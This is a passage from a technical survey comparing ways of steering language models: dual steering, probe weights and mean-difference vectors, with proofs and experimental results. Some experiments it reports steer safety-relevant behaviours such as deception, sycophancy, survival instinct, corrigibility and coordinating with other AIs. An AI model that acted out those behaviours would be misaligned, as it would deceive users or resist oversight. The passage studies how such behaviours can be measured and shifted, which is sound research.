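where m_λ is the total probability of the pairs after steering. In the original theorem the corresponding factor was fixed before steering began. This one depends on where λ ends up, and one can lower the sum by taking probability away from the pairs altogether. The smallest change therefore includes leakage to neutral words.

In the three-word example, "mother" is e² times as likely as "father" when it has 88.1% of their combined probability, or equivalently when P(mother) + 0.881 P(friend) = 0.881. We take the coefficients in this equation as δ = (1, 0.881). Adding δ until the ratio reaches e² moves λ to (2, 1.76) and raises "friend" from 33.3% to 41.0%. The reverse divergence there is 0.206, compared with 0.219 at the point with the same ratio where "friend" stays at 33.3%. A different target ratio would need a different δ, so no single vector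 can be used to read the concept off φ exactly in this vocabulary.

If m_λ stays constant, the leakage disappears and plain addition minimises the off-target change, in the reverse sense. Park and colleagues expect this in contexts where nearly all the probability is already on the pairs, provided the direction raises the words in pairs above the neutral ones. Their Gemma contexts start with at least 70% of the probability on three words from the pairs, so the tests are fairly favourable to plain addition in this respect.

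Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the reverse divergence for models that control robots. They prove that in an idealised policy, steering along the resulting straight line never lowers the expected value of a physical quantity. In OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained robot model, adding the bare probe direction achieved at most three quarters of the effect of a direction that also accounted for how the model turns its activations into movements.

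### Bad probes, long texts and earlier layers

Dual steering finds the least disruptive way to raise a probe's score, whatever the probe measures. In the earlier example with the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the trained probe (1, −0.3) has learned to associate French with men. Here φ is P(female) × (1, 0) + P(French) × (0.8, 0.6), and the probe equals 1.4 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6). Adding the probe to φ therefore lowers the probability of French words by 5 points for every 14 points that female words gain. Starting from the context (−1, 0), raising the probability of female words from 26.9% to 50% would lower that of French words from 31.0% to 22.8%, whereas the clean probe (1, 0) would leave it at 31.0%.

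Another problem is that the theorem assumes all contexts with the same probe score give the concept the same probability, including contexts unlike any in the training data. Park and colleagues found that this does not hold for real probes. At the same probe score, embeddings produced by dual steering usually give the target concept a lower probability than natural contexts do, so the probe score overestimates the effect of steering. Dual steering still had fewer side effects than plain addition in their tests.

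Like the intervention theorem, the theorem on side effects covers only the next word. Entesari and colleagues studied whole responses, using steering vectors that they add just before the softmax and tune to raise a reward. For small vectors and a response of fixed length, they prove that the gradient of the KL divergence over the whole response can be computed, to first order, by treating each position separately and averaging its covariance over typical beginnings of the response. The effects of steering one word on later words are therefore second-order while the vectors are small. The proof does not cover strong steering, where side effects are worst.

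Finally, φ(λ) is defined only where a softmax turns λ into probabilities. Most steering is done many layers earlier, where an activation has no expected word vector of its own. In *FishBack*, Wang and colleagues treat dual steering as a method for the output layer only. To get a conversion for earlier layers, they carry the covariance Cov(γ | λ) back through the layers in between.

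## When should a probe's own weights, or the mean difference, steer well?

Dual steering computes a new covariance matrix for every word it steers, and even the fixed conversion inverts a matrix that may be badly conditioned. Many people who steer models skip both and add a probe's weights or the mean difference instead. The theory gives conditions under which adding either of these directions should work.

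### Plain addition at the last layer

Adding cγ̄_W to the context embedding, with c > 0, changes the log-odds within each counterfactual pair by cα(γ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W). Since γ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W is a squared length, the log-odds always rise. In a real model, the steps between paired words are only roughly parallel across pairs, but a pair's log-odds still rise as long as its step is within 90 degrees of the added direction.

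A displacement v along the probe's weights γ̄_W raises the concept's log-odds more than any other displacement of the same length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, vᵀγ̄_W is at most the product of the two lengths, with equality only when v points along γ̄_W. The non-profit research group EleutherAI also observes in a blog post on steering that if one knows the weights with which a model reads a concept, the strongest edit is to add those weights. In the example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", a displacement of length 1 raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1 along the probe, but by only 0.6 along the embedding direction.

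Steering this way risks side effects, such as the rise of 0.8 for "roi" relative to "king" in that example. A fast effect per unit of length is also a weak reason to choose a direction at the last layer, because a change of coordinates can change the length of a displacement without changing any probability.

### How far apart the two directions can be

Adding γ̄_W has no side effects on separable concepts when γ̄_W is parallel to the embedding direction Mγ̄_W. This means γ̄_W is an eigenvector of M, so multiplying it by M changes only its length. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the eigenvectors are the principal axes of the cloud of word vectors. If the cloud is equally wide in all directions, every vector is an eigenvector.

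Adding the probe's own weights can be right even when the cloud of unembedding vectors is not equally spread in all directions. Park and colleagues left the diagonal matrix D free, so the ordinary dot product also counts as a causal inner product if some choice of D fits it. This happens when the concepts' directions are perpendicular to one another and lie along the cloud's principal axes.

In other cases, the angle between the two directions depends on the condition number κ of M, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest:

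cos(γ̄_W, Mγ̄_W) ≥ 2√κ / (κ + 1).

To prove this, let a and b be the smallest and largest eigenvalues, and scale γ̄_W to length 1. Let E[m] be the average eigenvalue, weighting each by the share of γ̄_W's squared length along its eigenvector.

1. Every eigenvalue m lies between a and b, so (m − a)(b − m) ≥ 0, which rearranges to m² + ab ≤ (a + b)m.
2. Averaging gives E[m²] + ab ≤ (a + b)E[m].
3. A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so 2√(ab E[m²]) ≤ (a + b)E[m].
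4. The cosine is E[m]/√E[m²]. By step 3 it is at least 2√(ab)/(a + b), and dividing top and bottom by a gives the formula.

The bound is 0.8 for κ = 4 and 0.2 for κ = 100. In the four-word example, the eigenvalues of Cov(γ) are 0.45 and 0.05, so κ = 9 and the bound is 0.6. The actual cosine is also 0.6, the lowest value possible for this condition number.

The worst case arises when γ̄_W lies almost entirely along the widest axis of the word cloud, with a share 1/(κ + 1) of its squared length along the narrowest. At κ = 100 that share is about 1%, yet the converted vector points mostly along the narrow axis. If that 1% is real, the conversion is right and plain addition is far off, but if it is estimation noise, the conversion mostly amplifies it, so a low cosine is not always an argument against plain addition.

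For real models the bound may guarantee very little. The eigenvalue ratios that Acharya and colleagues measured, which are probably inflated, would give minimum cosines between 0.004 and 0.04.

The quantity κ also limits how much plain addition disturbs the rest of the vocabulary. By the Kantorovich inequality, the standard deviation of the logit changes is at most (κ + 1)/(2√κ) times its minimum, which the converted vector achieves. This factor is 1.25 for κ = 4 and about 5 for κ = 100. In the four-word example, the factor is 1.67 and the actual ratio is 0.64/0.5 = 1.28.

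All these numbers depend on the coordinates. In whitened coordinates, κ is 1 and plain addition is the same as the conversion. So plain addition should work well if training tends to produce coordinates in which κ is small, or at least the important concepts lie near the principal axes.

### Why training may bring the two directions together

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect this. In its simplified model of language, a context fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and each word corresponds to one complete set of values for these concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves sex open, so "king" and "queen" both remain possible.

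When a context does determine the sex, words of the other sex have a probability of exactly zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart. In the simplest version, u is the difference between two words, v is the difference between two contexts, and training minimizes exp(−uᵀv). Each update moves u toward v and v toward u, so their sum grows and their difference shrinks. If they start perpendicular with length 1 and the updates are small, their cosine is P/√(1 + P²) when their dot product is P, which gives 0.95 at P = 3.

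Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this for a single concept. If all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the steps between words and the difference between contexts all converge to the same direction. Random starting vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly meet this condition.

The result is consistent with the argument that a model's probabilities cannot single out an inner product, because gradient descent uses more than the probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a context embedding is a combination of word vectors, and each update adds a multiple of it to the context embedding. Training of this kind is therefore a form of plain addition, and it relies on the dot product of the coordinates it runs in. The effect should be weaker in a real language model, because a deep network computes the context embedding and the updates change the network's weights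 rather than the embedding directly.

Jiang and colleagues trained such models in simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts. The average cosine between the steps in the two spaces was 0.97 to 0.99, with standard errors of at most 0.005 over 10 to 100 runs. Yao and colleagues say a geometric fact should hold across training runs before anyone generalizes from it. These results partly meet that requirement, but only for toy models.

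Once the model has learned the right probabilities, the word step for one concept is provably perpendicular to the context difference for an unrelated one. If each concept's word step and context difference also point in the same direction, unrelated concepts are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, and adding a probe's weights is the correct way to steer.

For LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues took sentences from translated books in four language pairs. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the context embeddings of the two versions, and compared this average with the unembedding directions of the 27 concepts from the earlier study. The French–Spanish average was closer to the directions of related language concepts than to the others. But the cosines were well below those in the simulations, and Jiang and colleagues describe the alignment as partial. They suggest that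 some concepts may need more than one dimension, in which case a cosine between two single directions would miss part of the agreement.

Later findings have been mixed. Park and colleagues found that many separable concepts in Gemma-2B are far from orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, so alignment is not universal. Acharya and colleagues found a tendency toward high-variance directions for word vectors but toward low-variance ones for last-layer activations, which is also evidence against full alignment.

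Orthogonality is also weak evidence that training has aligned anything, since *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds it almost everywhere. Jiang and colleagues found nearly orthogonal directions in their simulations even for concepts that depended on one another. They suggest this happens because the steps within a concept grow long while the dot products between concepts stay small, which pushes the cosines toward zero.

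The all-or-none theorem of Marconato and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns properties that are preserved by every invertible change of coordinates. Some of these changes can make γ̄_W and λ̄_W differ where they had coincided, so whether they coincide can only be a fact about particular training runs.

### The best probe when activations are noisy

Most probes come from labeled activations, not word pairs, and they differ from the mean difference for another reason. Suppose the activations with and without a concept form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at λ is

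log [p₁(λ) / p₀(λ)] = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)ᵀλ + constant,

because the quadratic terms λᵀΣ⁻¹λ are the same for both and cancel. The best probe is therefore w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, which statisticians call the Fisher discriminant. As Sadeghi and Becker note, no other score separates two such classes with a higher AUROC, the chance that a random activation with the concept scores higher than a random one without it.

Take Δμ = (1, 0), and let both entries have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.8. The concept changes only the first entry, but the second entry shares most of its noise. The best probe is proportional to (1, −0.8), which uses the second entry to cancel noise in the first. Its AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.76 for a probe that uses Δμ itself as weights. The cosine between the two is 0.78. (The condition number of Σ happens to be 9 here, so the bound from before would have allowed 0.6.)

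As with the earlier probe (1, −1), adding these weights to an activation would also lower the second entry, which the concept leaves alone.

The covariance undoes the adjustment, since Σw = Δμ. One doesn't even need the covariance within the classes. If a share π of the activations have the concept, the covariance of all activations together is Σ_λ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and so

Σ_λw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)Δμ.

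With equal classes, the probe w = (2.78, −2.22) becomes (1.69, 0), which points along Δμ.

Sadeghi and Becker take this conversion from Haufe and colleagues (2014), who worked on brain recordings. In their terms, the probe w is a filter and Σ_λw is its pattern. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same formula to a support vector machine, a different kind of linear classifier. It calls the filter a backward model and the pattern a forward model.

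Computing the pattern Σ_λw doesn't require a large matrix, because each entry is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's score. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* computes its patterns as the covariance between each brain connection and the predicted score.

The pattern describes how activations differ when the score is higher. Using it as a steering vector also assumes that switching the concept on leaves the noise unchanged. This is true by construction in the Gaussian example, but one cannot confirm it from recorded activations alone.

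### Trained probes fall somewhere in between

Real probes are seldom exactly Σ⁻¹Δμ. Logistic regression that starts from zero weights takes its first step along the sum of (yᵢ − ½)λᵢ over the examples, where yᵢ is the label, 1 or 0. With equally many examples of each class, that sum is a positive multiple of Δμ. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) makes this point and adds that later steps may deviate considerably, especially with few examples. Sadeghi and Becker note that if there are fewer examples than dimensions and a probe can separate them perfectly, its direction tends toward the one with the widest gap between the classes as the penalty on large weights goes to zero. That direction need not be the Fisher discriminant.

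Sadeghi and Becker describe the range in between with the formula (Σ + ρI)⁻¹Δμ. The number ρ controls how far the probe ignores the covariance. In the two-entry example:

| Direction | Weights, up to scale | AUROC | Cosine with Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe (ρ = 0) | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ρ = 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Mean difference (very large ρ) | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

A heavily regularized probe should therefore steer much like the mean difference. How much regularization this takes depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Setting ρ = 1 would give nearly the mean difference in LLaMA, but in Gemma ρ would be less than a thousandth of the average variance.

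The penalty also makes the probe depend on the choice of coordinates. Yao and colleagues point out that a probe fitted with the usual penalty on squared weights transforms correctly only when the coordinates are rotated or reflected. If the coordinates are stretched, refitting gives a different probe rather than the old one in new units.

Steering by adding a probe also requires choosing its length, which the labels do not fix. Inference-Time Intervention, which Yao and colleagues discuss, scales the probe to length 1 and then multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. The displacement then stays consistent under rotating the space or multiplying all activations by the same number, but not under stretching one axis.

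### What the mean difference contains

Steering with the mean difference requires neither a conversion nor an inner product. Im and Li argue for it using contrastive pairs, in which the same prompt has one response with the desired behavior and one without it. If h₊ and h₋ are the two activations, the vector v that minimizes the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖² is the average of h₊ − h₋, because the mean minimizes the average squared distance to the data. This holds for every inner product, so a change of coordinates doesn't affect it.

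The theorem defines "optimal" by the distance between activations, but the purpose of steering is to change what the model writes. The average of the differences also equals the difference of the averages, so pairing the responses differently would leave the vector unchanged. Carefully matched pairs are still useful because they keep the two sets alike in everything except the behavior.

If the sets differ in something else, Δμ contains that too. Return to the four words, whose embedding directions are λ̄_W = (1, −4/3) for sex and λ̄_Z = (0, 5/3) for language. Suppose that 40% of the texts about men are French but only 10% of those about women, and that each concept moves the context embedding along its own direction. Then

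Δμ = λ̄_W − 0.3λ̄_Z = (1, −1.83).

Adding this vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, as intended, but lowers those of "roi" against "king" by 0.3.

A trained probe may give language more or less weight than that. If the noise in the context embedding's sex score has variance 0.5, the Fisher discriminant's weight on the language score is −0.91 times its weight on the sex score, because language provides extra evidence. If the variance is only 0.05, the factor is −0.09, since the sex score is nearly sufficient. Converting either probe with the activation covariance returns the same Δμ, including the −0.3. The conversion removes weights that only cancel noise, but it keeps the real association between sex and language in the texts.

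### A worst-case argument for the mean difference

There is still a reason to prefer Δμ when one doesn't know how the model itself reads a concept. In an EleutherAI blog post, Belrose considers labels that may be wrong or fail to capture the intended concept. For example, someone who wants to steer toward truth may have labels that reflect common misconceptions, while the model relies on a related concept of its own.

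Belrose assumes that the model reads out its own version of the concept linearly, with unknown weights β, and that this readout predicts our labels at least slightly better than a constant guess. The first theorem is that βᵀΔμ must then be positive. To prove this, suppose βᵀΔμ is zero or negative.

1. The average score βᵀλ + c is then no higher for the examples labeled 1 than for those labeled 0.
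2. For a convex loss function, replacing every score by the average of its class cannot increase the average loss (Jensen's inequality).
3. Replacing both class averages by the overall average cannot increase the loss either, because this raises the scores of the examples labeled 1, or leaves them alone, and does the reverse for the others.
4. The result is a constant guess that is at least as good as the model's reading, which contradicts the assumption.

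The second theorem is the converse, that any β with βᵀΔμ > 0 predicts the labels better than a constant, given a suitable scale and offset. So if β predicts the labels better than a constant, we can conclude only that βᵀΔμ > 0.

Suppose we add a vector u that is not parallel to Δμ. Then u has a component perpendicular to Δμ, and β could have an arbitrarily large component pointing the opposite way. In that case, adding u would move the model's concept backward. Δμ is the only direction that never does this.

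In the Gaussian example, suppose the model's weights are a small multiple of β = (0.5, 1). Adding the mean difference (1, 0) raises βᵀλ by 0.5. Adding the best probe, (1, −0.8), changes it by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so steering with that probe would push the model the wrong way.

Like the theorem on pairs, this result does not depend on the coordinates, because βᵀΔμ is a probe applied to a displacement. But it guarantees little, because a permitted β can be almost perpendicular to Δμ, so the concept may barely move. The argument also puts no limit on side effects, and it does not distinguish between plausible and implausible readings, even though some implausible ones predict the labels hardly better than chance. If we had reason to think the model's weights resemble those of an accurate probe, the case for Δμ would be weaker. The argument is more relevant to concepts such as truth and to earlier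 layers, because for "king" and "queen" at the last layer we know β exactly, as the difference between their word vectors.

Mean differences can also be used to erase a concept. A later post by EleutherAI derives a formula for this when the labels are known. For a concept with two values, it amounts to subtracting (y − π)Δμ from each activation. Both classes then have the same mean, so by the first theorem no linear probe can beat a constant guess. *MidSteer* proves that the standard way of erasing a concept with steering vectors is a special case of optimal erasure.

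A common alternative to adding the mean difference is to project it out, which replaces λ by λ − (uᵀλ)u with u = Δμ/‖Δμ‖. This also uses the mean difference as a probe, so unlike addition it needs an inner product. Yao and colleagues give the example of a well-known study of refusal that added a mean difference in one experiment, projected it out in another, and treated both as evidence for a single direction.

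### Four conversions compared

The conversions from this and the previous sections all find the displacement v that raises a probe's score wᵀv by a given amount while minimizing vᵀNv, for some positive matrix N. The solution is always a multiple of N⁻¹w, so the conversions differ only in the choice of N. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each conversion to γ̄_W = (1, 0) in the four-word example, using the texts in which French passages are mostly about men. It gives the change in the log-odds of "roi" against "king" per unit increase in the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

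| Multiply the probe by | Cost it minimizes | Same displacement in all coordinates? | Side effect on "roi" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (plain addition) | Euclidean length | Only under rotations and reflections | +0.8 |
| Inverse vocabulary covariance | Variance of the logit changes, all words equal | Yes | 0 |
| Inverse covariance at the current probabilities | Variance of the logit changes, words weighted by probability | Yes | 0 |
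| Activation covariance Σ_λ | Size of the move relative to the natural spread of activations | Yes | −0.3 |

When γ becomes Aγ + b, the probe w becomes Aw and each of the last three matrices K becomes A⁻ᵀKA⁻¹, so Kw becomes A⁻ᵀKw, as a displacement should. Plain addition fails this test because the identity matrix stays the same. Adding a multiple of the identity before inverting makes the other three matrices fail too, as in the algorithm that Park and colleagues use for dual steering.

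Plain addition gives the same direction as the vocabulary conversion when γ̄_W is a principal axis of the word cloud. The two inverse covariances give the same direction when all words are equally likely, or when the model chooses each concept independently, as in the four-word example. In that example, the activation covariance also gives this direction if sex and language are uncorrelated in the texts. The covariance of the context embeddings is then aλ̄_Wλ̄_Wᵀ + bλ̄_Zλ̄_Zᵀ, where a and b are the variances of the two concepts. Multiplying γ̄_W by this covariance gives aλ̄_W, however common each concept is.

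When sex and language are correlated in the texts, either conversion can be reasonable. The vocabulary conversion is better for changing only the sex, because its side effect on language is zero. The activation covariance moves the context embedding toward where texts about women usually lie, and those texts are less often in French. This may be safer if unusual activations cause problems later in the model.

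The choice also depends on the probe. Neither the inverse covariances nor dual steering can fix a bad one. Multiplying a Fisher discriminant by the activation covariance just returns the mean difference, which one could compute directly from the labeled data. But one can also multiply γ̄_W by the activation covariance, which requires only word pairs and a sample of unlabeled text.

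## Which steers better in experiments, the probe or the mean difference?

The mean difference usually steers better. How much better depends on the concept, the texts used to compute the two vectors, and how strongly researchers steer with each one. Most comparisons use a model's middle layers, where people usually steer, but Park and colleagues' theorems apply to the last layer.

### Comparisons up to 2025

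Li and colleagues (2023) introduced inference-time intervention to make a model more truthful. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each attention head (a component that carries information between word positions), picked the heads with the most accurate probes, and added a direction to the output of those heads. For this direction, they tried the probe's weights, the mean difference, and a direction found by contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. The mean difference clearly steered best, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026).

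Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the same three kinds of direction in *The Geometry of Truth*. They had a model judge whether statements were true and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They then steered the model on false statements and recorded how much of the gap between false and true statements this closed, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that false statements get the same probability difference as true ones. The mean difference had the largest effect, including on statements unlike those used to compute the directions, although as a probe it was less accurate than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and only about as accurate in the 13- and 70-billion versions.

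Im and Li made the comparison on a wider set of behaviours. They steered a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model on two-option multiple-choice questions in which one option showed the behaviour. They added every vector at layer 13 and recorded the average probability of that option's letter.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 68.9% | 41.7% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 85.7% | 79.5% |
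| Taking one box in Newcomb's problem | 65.1% | 54.0% |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 40.3% |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 43.1% |
| Wealth-seeking | 63.8% | 55.8% |

The mean difference beats the probe in every row, by 15 points on average. It also won on every dataset when Im and Li subtracted the vectors to suppress the behaviours. But the table doesn't show whether the probe lost because its direction was worse or because its vector was too short. Im and Li scaled the probe to one standard deviation of the activations along it, as Li and colleagues had done, and chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 on separate questions. Their illustrative example shows that this scaling can leave the probe's vector far shorter than the shift it should reproduce. If three times that length was still too short, that partly explains why the probe lost. The probability of an answer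 letter also doesn't reflect a vector's side effects on the model's other behaviour.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), made the mean difference a standard baseline. Sadeghi and Becker cite it for the finding that a probe and a mean difference can detect a concept equally well and still differ when used for steering. Prompting and fine-tuning did better than steering in AxBench's tests.

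Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, followed the AxBench recipe and built both vectors for each concept from 50 synthetic texts that showed the concept and 50 that didn't. They used 150 concepts, from "response contains emojis" to "responds in the persona of a caring peer", and 50 prompts. A language model judged each steered response and counted it as a success only if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The model's labels agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

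| Model | Success with mean difference | Success with probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

The mean difference steers clearly better than the probe in one model and slightly worse in two. The rates appear to be averages over all the strengths tried, 45 for the mean difference and 18 for the probe, so part of each gap may come from the choice of strengths. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe needed a multiplier about 20 times as large as the mean difference did for a comparable effect. The probe's useful range of multipliers was more than 20 times lower in LLaMA than in the other two models. The labels do not determine a probe's length, so a multiplier that works for one probe may not work for another.

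### What counts as an equal push?

Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors by the gap between the classes, so that strength 1 would move the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. Only the mean difference can do this exactly. Steering along any other direction can only match the two averages' projections onto that direction, which requires a displacement of length c‖Δμ‖, where c is the cosine between that direction and Δμ.

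This scaling favours the mean difference. The probe moves activations by c²‖Δμ‖ along Δμ, where c is the cosine between the probe and Δμ, so a probe with a cosine of 0.5 moves them only a quarter as far in that direction as the mean difference does. If both steering vectors had the same length, the probe would move them half as far. If the model responds mainly to movement along Δμ, a third of this probe's shortfall comes from the scaling.

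Bajwa and Poesio tested steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They compared the mean difference, logistic regression and an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each word before it classifies. They steered five neighbouring layers at once. The model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present, and they scored the shift toward "yes" on Marks and Tegmark's scale.

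In steering for deception at strength 2, the mean difference scored 1.53 and logistic regression scored 0.13. For high stakes, on real conversations that differed from the training data, the mean difference scored 1.34 and logistic regression scored 0.32. In both cases a logistic-regression probe was the best detector on new kinds of text. On one set of deception scenarios, adding the logistic-regression direction lowered the model's judgment that the assistant was deceptive by 0.087, while adding the mean difference raised it by 0.046.

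The order reversed for sycophancy, where the attention probe steered best, at 0.77 on new material, and the mean difference gave the best detector when Bajwa and Poesio took it from the last word only. They suspect the data are the reason. The sycophantic and candid replies differ almost only in their final word, so averaging activations over the whole reply dilutes the difference. They built both the mean difference and the plain logistic-regression vector from such averages, and they never steered with the last-word mean difference.

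Their second measure was a language model's rating of what Llama wrote under steering. On new material these ratings hardly changed, even where the yes-or-no measure changed a lot, so a vector can change how a model judges a transcript without much effect on what it writes. The exception was the mean difference for sycophancy at strength 1, which raised the rating from about 1 to above 9 out of 10. At the same strength, the yes-or-no measure fell below zero and coherence dropped to 4.2 or lower out of 10.

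### A range of directions with a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker designed their experiment to remove the problem of unequal pushes. They compared a whole range of directions and gave each the same allowance of side effects. The range is

w_r ∝ (Σ + rI)⁻¹Δμ,

which is the earlier formula with r in place of ρ. It runs from a covariance-adjusted detector at small r to the mean difference at large r. They state r in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and used 13 values from τ/1000 to 1000τ, plus Δμ itself.

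The probes in this range come from a formula rather than from training. With several thousand dimensions and fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, so for very small r the formula approaches the part of Δμ that lies outside all the variation within the classes, rather than the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker therefore limit their conclusions to this family. Their paper is a preprint.

They studied instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. For truthfulness they used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which come with lists of true and false answers. For sentiment they used 2,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. They estimated directions on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half.

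To steer, they replaced an activation h by h + a‖h‖w_r, where a is the strength, from the last word of the prompt onward. They measured two effects:

- For truthfulness, the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer.
- For sentiment, the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones, after the first 24 words of a review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

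The side effect K is the average KL divergence between the model's next-word distributions before and after steering, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Dual steering minimises the same quantity for a given probe score, but here the researchers measure it on unrelated text. They set the allowed K to the value that the mean difference produces at a = 0.1, or at a = 0.01 in Gemma, whose activation vectors are much longer. For every other direction, they estimate the steering effect at the same K by interpolating between six measured strengths.

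The allowances were small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. For a small push, K is about half the variance of the logit changes, so 0.002 nats means logits on neutral text change by about 0.06. The effect on the target was much larger. In LLaMA, the mean difference for sentiment raised the log-odds of positive words by 0.85, which multiplies their odds by 2.3.

The best probes were near r = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference Δμ had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. The directions that steered most strongly were between 10τ and 316τ, much nearer Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker also compared the sets of directions within one standard error of the best, and the set for steering was closer to Δμ than the set for probing in all six cases.

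Whether the probe steers as well as the mean difference depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, it had 99% to 111%. Sadeghi and Becker also chose an intermediate direction for sentiment using one half of the test data, and on the other half it had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference. For truthfulness, no direction beat the mean difference by the 10% they had required in advance.

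### The effect of using the same texts

In these runs, the probe and the steering vector were used on different texts. The sentiment probe was given the first 120 words of a review, whereas the steering prompt had 24 words and a closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matched texts. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the mean difference's effect, for the direction at r = τ and for the intermediate direction chosen on separate data.

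| | r = τ, original texts | r = τ, matched texts | Intermediate, original texts | Intermediate, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

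With matched texts, the sentiment probe no longer performed well, and the intermediate direction kept a clear lead only in Qwen. The robust finding is that in all six cases, the strongest steering directions still lay closer to Δμ than the best probes did.

Gemma's truthfulness row is an exception to the idea that a probe always steers worse than the mean difference. Matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the effect of Gemma's mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19. The other directions look strong by comparison mostly because the mean difference became weaker. This control doesn't identify which change mattered, because it also changed the separator between question and answer and shortened the reviews from which the sentiment directions came.

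Sadeghi and Becker then tested ten layers in each model, for 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The ordering held in 59 of them. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered better than the mean difference at every layer where the mean difference had an effect, but all these runs used the unmatched texts.

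The choice of allowance matters little. With K set anywhere from a quarter to four times its original value, the best steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond in every case. Rotating activations toward a direction instead of adding it gave the same ordering in the four cases where rotation could use up the allowance. For some directions, though, the rotation's gate opened more often on the test prompts than on neutral text, so the rotation results are weak evidence for the size of an intermediate direction's advantage.

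### A bad detector that steers

As a probe, Gemma's mean difference Δμ had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, barely better than guessing, yet it steered both concepts. A probe picks up all variation along Δμ, so if activations of the same class vary widely in that direction, the variation obscures the difference between classes. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so the spread within a class doesn't change the shift.

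Sadeghi and Becker also tested a simple explanation for the weakness of probes. They assumed that only the component of a push that lies along Δμ changes the behaviour. If so, when pushes along w_r and Δμ cause the same side effect, the effect of w_r relative to that of Δμ is the cosine between them times the ratio of the push sizes. The cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and the push along w_r could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so the probes should have between about a third and two thirds of the effect of Δμ.

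Across the 14 directions, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00, and they correctly located the peak in all six cases. The predicted effect sizes were less accurate. For truthfulness in LLaMA at r = τ, the rule predicted 38%, but the measured value was 21%. For sentiment in Qwen at 100τ, it predicted 119%, but the measured value was 151%, so something other than the component along Δμ must have contributed to the steering.

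### Moving probes and steering vectors to another model

A direction from one model must be mapped into another model's space before it can be used there. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts, without any concept labels, and used the probe law and the steering law described earlier to move probes and mean differences. Three models form six ordered pairs, so the two concepts give 12 cases.

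A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. The way to detect a concept may therefore be more similar across models than the way to change it.

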